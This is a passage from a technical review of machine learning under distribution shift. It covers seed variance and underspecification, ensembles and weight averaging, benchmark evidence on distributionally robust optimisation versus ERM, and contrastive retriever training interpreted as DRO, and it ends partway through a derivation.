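McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task from the group DRO experiments. Between runs, they changed only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on new MultiNLI examples was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run.

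They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other failures were the same in every run. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", the models almost always labelled "The senators helped the managers" as following from it. Accuracy on these pairs was between 0% and 4%. With so little variation between runs, the problem is bias, which a more stable training method would not fix.

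In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected, and the second with about 4.5%.

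They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger one, BiT. To test for distribution shift, they used ImageNet pictures with severe artificial corruptions and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Mean accuracy (standard deviation between runs) | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
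| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread between runs grows by up to 24 times but is still small compared with the fall in average accuracy. Choosing the best ResNet-50 run would recover a few of the 56 points lost on pixelated images. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to which run would do best on the corrupted images.

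However, overall accuracy misses much of the disagreement between runs, because two runs can make the same number of mistakes on different pictures. Pairs of ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. The variance term in the decomposition measures this disagreement on individual examples.

Linear models have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection of variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British test data but varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between their performance on the two sets of people was only 0.135.

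*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) provides evidence that models trained with different seeds disagree most where examples are few. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. The seed still affects larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, even without a deliberate distribution shift. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

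Distribution shift often increases a model's risk more through bias than through variance between training runs. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured both on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and weather effects. Both rose, but bias accounted for most of the increase in risk.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. If $M$ runs of the same recipe each have variance $\mathrm{var}$ at some input, and any two of them have covariance $\mathrm{cov}$, their average has variance

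$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}.$$

If each model has a variance of 0.10 and each pair of models has a covariance of 0.04, averaging 20 models reduces the variance to 0.043. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.04. In the energy example, averaging models trained on the same 103 buildings would not reduce the variance at all, because least squares gives the same answer every time.

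Averaging also leaves the bias unchanged, so it approaches the average run, not the best one. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, the mean accuracy was 19% and the best single run reached 66%. A majority vote of all 100 models could be right on at most 38% of these pairs, since the vote is right on a pair only if at least half the models are.

The training recipe with the least variance between runs does not necessarily produce the best ensemble. Jordan weakened the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways, either by removing 80% of the data or by removing augmentation (the random flips and other changes applied to each picture). Mean accuracy was about 87.5% in both cases. Accuracy varied more between runs without augmentation, with 3.5 times the variance, yet a large ensemble of those models reached 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for an ensemble of the models trained on less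 data.

An ensemble has to run every member on each new input. Weight averaging avoids this cost by averaging the models' parameters to produce a single model. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that the two approaches give nearly the same predictions when the parameters are close together. For squared error and labels without noise, the expected target risk of the averaged model is

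$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\mathrm{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The last term, called locality, depends on $\bar\Delta^2$, the expected squared distance from the averaged parameters to those of the model furthest from them. The models should therefore differ in their predictions, to keep the covariance low, but not too much in their parameters.

The DiWA method fine-tunes the same pretrained network many times with moderately different settings and then averages the resulting weights. With extreme settings, or different starting weights for the final classifier, the average could be worse than the networks it combines. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that helps explain why. The BERT runs that handled word overlap well and those that failed lie in separate low-loss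 regions of parameter space. An average of parameters from both regions may fall between them, where the loss is high.

The decomposition also suggests that averaging can help more when the inputs shift than when the relation between input and label changes. Under simplifying assumptions about very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues prove that the variance on the target grows as its inputs move away from the source's. A change in the relation between input and label mostly adds bias instead. Weight averaging failed on Colored MNIST because the individual models relied on colour, and so did their average.

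DiWA was tested on five DomainBed datasets in which mainly the inputs change between domains, such as from photographs to drawings. Each test trains a model on several domains and measures its accuracy on another. The methods below all started from the same pretrained network and used a classifier trained before the rest of the network.

| Method | Average accuracy on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| ERM, single model | 65.6% |
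| Weights averaged along one run | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 68.0% |

Averaging along a single run gives 1.5 of the 2.4 points that DiWA gains over ERM. DiWA's best result is 1.1 points above the previous record of 66.9%, set by SWAD, which also averages along one run. But SWAD started with a random classifier, and DiWA reached only 67.1% with 60 runs when it started the same way. Most of DiWA's lead therefore came from the better initial classifier.

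### Whether averaging reduces degradation

The DomainBed scores show higher target accuracy, which is not the same as less degradation. For the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, an exact identity separates the two. If $\bar B$ is the average score of the members, $B_{\mathrm{ens}}$ the ensemble's score and $V$ the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes and averaged over examples, then

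$$\bar B-B_{\mathrm{ens}}=V.$$

Suppose two models see a picture of a dog, and one gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. With two classes, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble averages their probabilities to 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance, $V$. If the members disagree more on the target than on the source, the ensemble's score therefore worsens less than the members' average score, by exactly the increase in $V$.

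Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, confirm that ensemble members usually disagree more under a shift. Among single image classifiers, source accuracy largely predicts target accuracy (see the next section). Ensembles of four networks followed the same relationship, so they were about as accurate on the target as single models with the same source accuracy. This held for shifts from CIFAR-10 to a similar collection with pictures from another source, and from ImageNet to a newly collected test set. The results were similar for log loss and Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures.

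In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and a single larger network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer version of its test set. Their improvements over a single small network were largely on the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. Tripuraneni and colleagues offer a possible reason why a larger network can match an ensemble. In a simplified model of a neural network, adding parameters never increases the variance on the target distribution once there are enough to fit the training data.

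An ensemble reliably improves on its members, but Abe and colleagues found that it was no more robust than its source accuracy would predict. They tested ensembles of image classifiers, so it is still unclear whether the same is true of averaged weights of fine-tuned models.

### Merging fine-tuned models

Recent work often merges models fine-tuned on different data, which makes the locality condition harder to meet. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) argues that plain averaging becomes less reliable for medical images when the models come from different domains, because they may have learned different features. But in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026), every merging method tested beat the original pretrained model on unseen domains by at least 6 percentage points, and the paper's own method, SCORE, also beat an ensemble. Lower variance may not explain the whole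 result, since some of the gain over the pretrained model may come from fine-tuning itself, and merging models trained on different domains also combines what they have learned.

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, use only two fine-tuned models and the pretrained one. Their method tries different mixtures of the three and keeps those that do best on validation data from a shifted distribution. The merged model beat both fine-tuned models, plain averaging and Model Stock (a fixed merging rule), including on shifted datasets that the search had not used. But the search needs examples from a shifted distribution, whereas DiWA uses only source data.

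Averaging can also stabilise an earlier stage of training. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) averages several sets of the weights that reweighting methods assign to training examples. This reduced prediction error under shift for every method tested. Averaging more than ten sets brought little further benefit.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists robustness to distribution shift as the key advantage of averaging several fine-tuned models. There is a good case that averaging raises target accuracy when the models share a starting point and the shift is in the inputs. The case that it reduces the loss of accuracy from source to target is weaker, because the merging studies report gains over the original models, ensembles and other merging rules. Testing that claim would require comparing merged models with single fine-tuned models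 of the same source accuracy, as Abe and colleagues did for ensembles.

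## Tests of robust training on real shifts

DRO minimises risk on the worst distribution in a chosen set, but a real shift is seldom the worst one, so only experiments can show whether DRO gives lower target risk than ERM on real shifts. Even if it does, this would not show that, among equally accurate models, those with lower loss variance degrade less. A robustly trained model may do better on the target only because it was already better on the source.

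DRO has shown no consistent advantage over ERM on natural shifts. The evidence on loss variance is indirect and mostly concerns how well source accuracy alone predicts target accuracy.

### Image benchmarks

Researchers who propose a training method for unfamiliar data often choose their own datasets and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), to test such methods under the same conditions, always on a domain left out of training. Most of the specialised methods only matched ERM, according to the summary in *OoD Bench* (2022). Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence of an advantage across the standard benchmarks. V-REx, a typical case, lost its large lead on Colored MNIST when it was tested on DomainBed with settings that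 had to come from the training environments.

*OoD Bench* suggests that no method leads across a mixed collection of datasets because the datasets contain two kinds of shift, and methods that help with one tend not to help with the other. Some shifts introduce new features, such as a different style of drawing. Others change how an existing feature relates to the label, like the reversed colours in Colored MNIST.

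WILDS, another benchmark from 2021, collects distribution shifts that arise in applications. It includes tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and animal photographs from cameras at new locations. Models did much worse on the new domains than on the training domains, and robust training methods did not generally close the gap.

### Tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods on census and traffic records. The methods included linear models and neural networks trained by ERM, and tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They also included five versions of DRO: CVaR and chi-square DRO, an outlier-robust version of each, and group DRO. For each pair of source and target, the researchers tried 200 configurations of each method and picked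 the best one using source data.

They studied seven shifts in detail, and DRO was competitive in three and fell behind in the other four. Tree ensembles did well on the target in six, but their accuracy fell from source to target about as much as other methods' did, so they probably did well because they fitted the source better. Part of DRO's disadvantage came from its underlying model, because the DRO methods all trained neural networks, which are often weaker than tree ensembles on tabular data.

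The same four researchers published an extended version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, in 2026. It covers 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Again, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes a related analysis of 10,000 DRO models, in which the effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent across prediction tasks. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst-performing US state, which is close to what it is designed to improve.

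Some popular benchmarks could hardly have shown a benefit. Liu and colleagues measure how much a source-trained model loses by not having trained on the target, using the relative regret

$$\frac{R_Q(\theta_P)}{J_Q}-1,$$

where $\theta_P$ is the best model for the source and $J_Q$ is again the lowest reachable risk on the target. In several datasets that researchers often use to study demographic groups, this was small even when the source was the largest group and the target the smallest. A model that already does nearly as well as possible on the target leaves little for robust training to gain.

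Robust training can still change how errors are distributed across groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses five tabular datasets to compare methods that do not use group labels. The scores below are averages over the five datasets.

| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 |
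| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-square DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL-DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Chi-square DRO scored 3.1 points higher than the ERM network on the worst group and 2.1 points lower on average. The gap between its average and worst-group scores was 22 points, compared with 27 for the ERM network. But the benefit varied widely between datasets. On taxi data, chi-square DRO's worst-group score was 5 points above the ERM network's, while KL-DRO's was 9 points below. On bank data, all three DRO methods did worse than the ERM network on the worst group.

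*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) tested 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks and found a similar trade-off. Robust methods could narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but doing so lowered source accuracy. As with model C at the start, a smaller drop in accuracy did not make them the better choice.

### Where robust training has helped

Wen and Yang (2025) report one of the most favourable recent results in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*. They trained networks to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour, using data from California in 2023 and 2024. They then tested the networks on 14 datasets from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

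The uncertainty set consists of distributions that a diffusion model can produce. A diffusion model learns to generate new data resembling its training data, so these distributions can include plausible sequences that never occurred in the source. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the diffusion model to generate sequences that the forecasting network predicts poorly, with a limit on how badly the diffusion model may fit the original data. The second trains the forecasting network on those sequences.

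| Method | Average squared error on 14 shifted test sets |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0450 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 |
| Extra training on ordinary diffusion data | 0.0271 |
| Diffusion-based DRO | 0.0163 |

The full method reduced the error by 64% compared with standard training, and it had the lowest error on every test set. Extra training on generated data reduced the error by 40%, even without a search for difficult sequences. All the other methods started from the standard model and trained it further, so some of their advantage may come from longer training. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison, since both methods had 30 further rounds, and there the DRO method's error was 40% lower. However, the DRO method trained on 15 different generated datasets and its competitor on only one, so the variety of data may account for part of this reduction.

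Wen and Yang also tuned the model using information that a developer would often lack. They chose the size of the uncertainty set by its average performance across their validation datasets, and both smaller and larger sets performed worse. The Wasserstein distance between training and test data did not reliably indicate how much the shift harmed performance. Queensland's 2021 data were the furthest from the training data, at a distance of 0.305, and the DRO model's error on them was 0.0186. Its error was 0.0509 on Queensland's 2023 data, which were at a distance of 0.203.

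DRO also does well in simulations where the shift resembles those the method is designed to handle. In *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a regression problem depends on one uncertain number, and the test widens that number's range up to elevenfold. Every robust method had a much lower loss than ERM. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports errors roughly 2% to 11% below ERM's under artificial perturbations, but the error was already about 10% lower without any perturbation, so resistance to shifts does not fully explain the advantage.

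### When DRO chooses the same labels as ERM

Hu and colleagues showed that, for 0-1 loss, worst-case risk over a divergence ball ranks trained classifiers in the same order as ordinary error. Training uses smoother losses, and DRO does change the model with those, but the changes may not affect accuracy.

Suppose the right answer for some kind of input is "yes" 70% of the time, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4. Its log loss is 0.92 when the answer is "yes" and 0.51 otherwise. If the model raises that probability to 0.6, the losses are swapped, so the higher one occurs in 30% of cases instead of 70%. The worst-case risk over a divergence ball depends only on how often each loss occurs, so this change cannot raise it.

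If the model is flexible enough to treat each input separately, DRO therefore never gains from predicting the less likely label. Its predictions may be less confident than ERM's, but it can choose the same label for every input, and its accuracy then equals ERM's on every target. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. DRO can change the decisions of simpler models, because a model that cannot get every kind of input right must get some wrong, and the training objective can affect which ones.

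### When the model fits every training example

Once a network fitted every training example, group DRO had only small differences in training loss between groups left to reduce. But many different models can fit all the examples, so giving difficult examples extra weight earlier in training might still lead to a better model.

For linear models it does not. With squared error, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. If training starts from zero, the parameters always have the form

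$$\theta=\sum_i c_i x_i.$$

Suppose there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others. Fitting every label $y_i$ then requires

$$\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)\,c_j=y_i\quad\text{for every } i,$$

and exactly one set of coefficients $c_j$ satisfies these equations. The weights on the examples do not appear in them. As long as every weight stays positive, weighting changes how quickly training fits each example but not the final model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend this result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO.

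Ordinary networks do not follow the linear theory exactly, so exceptions are possible, such as group DRO's lead on Waterbirds under standard training. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that a low training loss for a small group does not guarantee high test accuracy, even when strong regularisation prevents a perfect fit.

### Outliers and wrong labels

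DRO tends to emphasise mislabelled examples, which can dominate its objective even when they are rare. Suppose 1% of the examples are mislabelled and have a loss of 5, another 9% are hard but correctly labelled and have a loss of 1, and the remaining 90% have a loss of 0.1. The mislabelled examples contribute 22% of the average loss. CVaR at the 5% level averages only the 5% of examples with the highest losses, which include all of the mislabelled examples and less than half of the hard ones. This average is 1.8, and the mislabelled examples contribute 56% of it.

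*DORO* (2021) proposes a simple remedy, which is to ignore the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with the highest losses before calculating the worst case. The developer sets $\varepsilon$ to the largest fraction of the data assumed to be outliers. In this example, $\varepsilon=0.01$ removes the mislabelled data, and the worst twentieth of the rest has an average loss of 1. However, the method identifies outliers only by their losses. If a genuine minority made up 1% of the data and had a loss of 6, DORO would discard that minority and keep the mislabelled data.

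*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead requires the weights to follow a simple rule based on each example's features. Such a rule can pick out a minority with recognisable features, but not examples whose labels are wrong at random. On synthetic data without label noise, this method and a competitor that gives more weight to misclassified examples both found the minority. With label noise, the competitor memorised the wrong labels, while this method still learned the correct pattern.

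Removing outliers does not solve every problem with DRO. Liu and colleagues tested outlier-robust versions of CVaR and chi-square DRO along with other DRO methods, and the DRO methods as a group still showed no consistent advantage.

### When the uncertainty set misses the shift

In tabular data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes. Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. When they applied the decomposition of Cai and colleagues, a change in this relation accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of the pairs. They suspect the cause is missing information. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what one needs to name the object in it.

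XGBoost predicted whether people in California earned more than \$50,000 a year with 81.7% accuracy, but the same model was 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. The relation between inputs and income had changed most for people with degrees in fields such as business, law and education. Jobs in these fields depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added a measure of how well each person spoke English. Accuracy was then 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, so the gap shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. Adding the same measure made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

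A divergence ball allows the relation between input and label to change, but its worst case makes surprising labels more common throughout the data, whereas the change in Puerto Rico affected particular people in a particular direction. Namkoong reports an experiment that shows the effect of this mismatch. The researchers ran KL-DRO, then trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution it had found. The ensembles' accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but their overall accuracy across the states dropped a lot.

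An uncertainty set can also be too large. Li and colleagues simulated ten stores that order stock before they know the demand. When demand rose by more than the developer had planned for, DRO generally had lower costs than ERM. But when the developer overestimated the rise and early stock was cheap, DRO led to such large orders that it cost substantially more than ERM.

A little information about the target can help avoid both mistakes. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, using target data to choose settings improved DRO markedly and also improved tree ensembles. Adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data helped too, especially when they came from the group for whom the relation had changed. If a developer can obtain such examples, training on them directly is an alternative to DRO.

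### How much source accuracy explains

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. They put both on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding point on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On many image datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

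| Source and target | Share of variation in target accuracy that the line explains ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to a new test set, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The line was usually below the diagonal, so models did worse on the target by a predictable amount. For CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour methods lay on the same line as modern networks. Changing the regularisation, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the same line.

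This makes it easy to mistake an effect of accuracy for an effect of variance. Suppose a shift lowers every model's accuracy by 0.5 on the probit scale. A model with a source accuracy of 80% then falls to 63%, while one with 95% falls only to 87%. The more accurate model also has lower variance under 0-1 loss (0.05 compared with 0.16). Across many such models, lower variance would correlate with less degradation, even though source accuracy determines both.

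A close fit leaves some room for other influences on target accuracy. At an $R^2$ of 0.99, a model's typical distance from the line is a tenth of the spread in target accuracy. If target accuracies centre on 80% with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale, models typically lie about 1.7 percentage points from the line. Some of that distance is sampling error, which is about 0.4 points for a test set of 10,000 images.

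Models with similar source accuracy differ much more in target accuracy on the shifts that are exceptions to the linear trend. On the tissue slides in WILDS, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed does not fully explain them. Strong data augmentation reduced the differences but did not remove them. The linear trend also did not hold for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise added to every pixel.

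Results on tabular data often depart from the line too. For each shift below, Liu and colleagues compared the source and target accuracies of 22 methods, with 200 configurations of each. The middle columns describe the best XGBoost model.

| Prediction and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed input-label relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
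| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

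Source accuracy predicts target accuracy best in the last two rows, where mainly the inputs change. The other rows follow this pattern only loosely. For example, the taxi shift is entirely a change in the relation between input and label, yet its $R^2$ is far higher than that of the accident data. $R^2$ also depends on how much the models' source accuracies differ, so it can be low partly because those accuracies are similar.

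*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports that source accuracy and the change in label proportions together explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy, which seems to contradict these results. But that figure appears to combine all 15 tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others on both source and target, which produces a high $R^2$ even if source accuracy is a poor predictor of which of two models for the same task will do better on the target.

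### Testing whether variance adds anything

These benchmarks compare training methods or source accuracies, so they do not show whether loss variance adds useful information. Abe and colleagues used the right kind of control, comparing ensembles with single models of equal source accuracy, but they studied variance between training runs. Var-DRO, a method from November 2025, measures how much the loss on each training example fluctuates during training, and lets examples with larger fluctuations gain more weight. A model's losses can be steady in this sense and still differ widely across examples.

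A direct test would train many different models on the same source and measure the accuracy of each on the source, $a_P$, and on the target, $a_Q$. It would also measure the standard deviation $s$ of each model's log loss on new source examples. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit scale, one would then fit

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=b_0+b_1\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+b_2\,s+\text{error}.$$

If lower variance helps even when accuracy is held fixed, $b_2$ should be negative. Each model's predicted probabilities need recalibrating before the log losses are computed, so that $s$ does not merely reflect how confident the model is. Since the variance bound applies to the loss itself, the test should also be run with average log loss replacing accuracy on both sides of the equation.

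The sign of $b_2$ should depend on the type of shift. If a shift makes hard examples more common, $b_2$ should be negative. Under the random shifts of Jeong and Rothenhäusler, its sign should vary from shift to shift, with an average value near zero. Models with higher variance would then move further from the line in both directions, so the test should examine the size of the departures as well as their direction. The test should also include the between-group standard deviation, which should predict better than $s$ when only the groups' shares change.

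Such a test needs many shifts, because evaluating thousands of models on one target gives precise evidence about that target only. The 169 source-target pairs that Liu and colleagues identified would be a good place to start. Their benchmark already has the models and their source and target accuracies, so the main addition would be each model's loss on individual source examples.

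## Retrievers: contrastive training and shifts in queries and documents

A retriever ranks documents for each query, so its scores vary across the candidate documents for a single query, and its losses vary across queries. Standard retriever training already penalises the variation in scores, but protection against a change in the mix of queries depends on the variation in losses.

### Dense retrieval, nDCG and BEIR

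A dense retriever turns each query and document into a vector (a list of numbers) and scores a document by how similar its vector is to the query's. An older method, BM25, scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but it has to learn such matches from training data.

The training data are queries paired with relevant documents. Training also needs non-relevant documents, called negatives, and *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a way to get them with little extra computation. In a batch of 100 questions, each question uses the passages that answer the other 99 as negatives. The best model in that paper also used one "hard" negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer.

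The usual measure of retrieval quality is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). A relevant document at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to a total over the first ten ranks, which is then divided by the highest total possible. If a query has two relevant documents and the retriever puts them at ranks 1 and 4, the total is $1+0.43$, the highest possible is $1+0.63$, and nDCG is 0.88. When relevance is graded, more relevant documents add more. The scores below are nDCG at ten multiplied by 100, averaged over queries.

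*BEIR* (Thakur et al., 2021) combines 18 datasets to test retrievers on material they were not trained on. The datasets cover nine tasks, including fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions. Most of the retrievers it tests were trained on MS MARCO, a collection of about 530,000 search queries with matching passages.

Queries, documents and what counts as relevant all differ between these datasets. The average query has 3 words in one dataset and 193 in another, and average document length ranges from 11 to 635 words. In ordinary search, a relevant document answers the question, but in duplicate-question search it is another question with the same meaning. This difference in relevance is a concept shift, because the same document can be relevant to the same query in one task and not in the other. Collections also change as new documents arrive, which the next section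 covers.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *COCO-DR*, measured the first two differences. MS MARCO's similarity to the BEIR datasets averaged 32% for query types and 35% for document words, where 100% means identical distributions. Dense retrievers did worst relative to BM25 on the datasets least like MS MARCO.

Raw scores can hide the effect of a shift, so they need to be compared with BM25's. ANCE, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO, scores 38.8 on that dataset and averages 38.9 on BEIR, so it appears not to degrade. But BM25 scores 22.8 on MS MARCO and 42.8 on BEIR, which means ANCE goes from 16 points ahead of BM25 to 4 points behind. The datasets differ in difficulty and in labelling. MS MARCO has about one labelled relevant document per query, while TREC-COVID, a BEIR dataset of coronavirus research, has nearly 500.

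Part of the dense retrievers' deficit is an artefact of labelling. Annotators often judge only the documents that existing systems have found, and those systems were mostly lexical, such as BM25. A dense retriever gets no credit for a relevant document that nobody judged. When Thakur and colleagues judged the unjudged documents for TREC-COVID, the scores of non-lexical retrievers rose significantly.

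### The contrastive loss as a robust average

Suppose a retriever gives the relevant document a score of $s^+$ and $n$ negatives the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The contrastive loss treats the scores as a choice among documents and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the right one:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. Many versions leave the relevant document out of the denominator, which makes the structure easier to see. Multiplying by $\tau$ then gives

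$$\tau L=A_\tau-s^++\tau\log n,\qquad A_\tau=\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)\Big).$$

The last term is constant, so training raises the relevant document's score and lowers $A_\tau$, a kind of average of the negatives' scores.

This average is the solution to a DRO problem. Let $q$ be any set of weights on the negatives that add up to 1, let $u$ be equal weights, and define $q^*_j$ as proportional to $\exp(s_j/\tau)$. Writing out the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

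$$\sum_j q_j s_j-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)=A_\tau-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The left side is therefore highest at $q=q^*$, where it equals $A_\tau$. So $A_\tau$ is the maximum, over all reweightings of the negatives, of the average score minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from equal weights.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this equivalence and expand it for scores that are close together compared with $\tau$:

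$$A_\tau\approx \bar s+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{2\tau},$$

where $\bar s$ is the negatives' mean score. Take four negatives with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.40 and their variance is 0.06.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Weight on the highest scorer | Robust average $A_\tau$ | Mean plus variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.466 | 0.460 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.664 | 0.700 |
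| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.731 | 1.000 |

If all four scores were 0.40, the robust average would be 0.40 at every temperature. Contrastive training thus pushes negatives towards even scores. But the variance formula works only at high temperatures. At $\tau=0.05$ it gives 1.0, which is higher than any of the four scores. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) describes how the loss weights all negatives equally at very high temperatures, while only the nearest negative matters as the temperature approaches zero. Retrievers are often trained at low temperatures, where the loss is more accurately described as penalising the highest-scoring negative than as penalising variance.

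Wu and colleagues tested the approximation by training image models on the mean and variance alone. These models reached 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. Models trained on the full contrastive loss with a tuned temperature reached 92.2% and 87.9%. Wu and colleagues also confirmed that lower temperatures reduced the variance of the negatives' scores.

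### What the temperature protects against

One can also set a limit $\rho$ on the KL divergence instead of charging for it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Semantics are Created Equal*, show that, apart from a small smoothing term, this amounts to

$$\min_{\tau}\ \{A_\tau+\tau\rho\},$$

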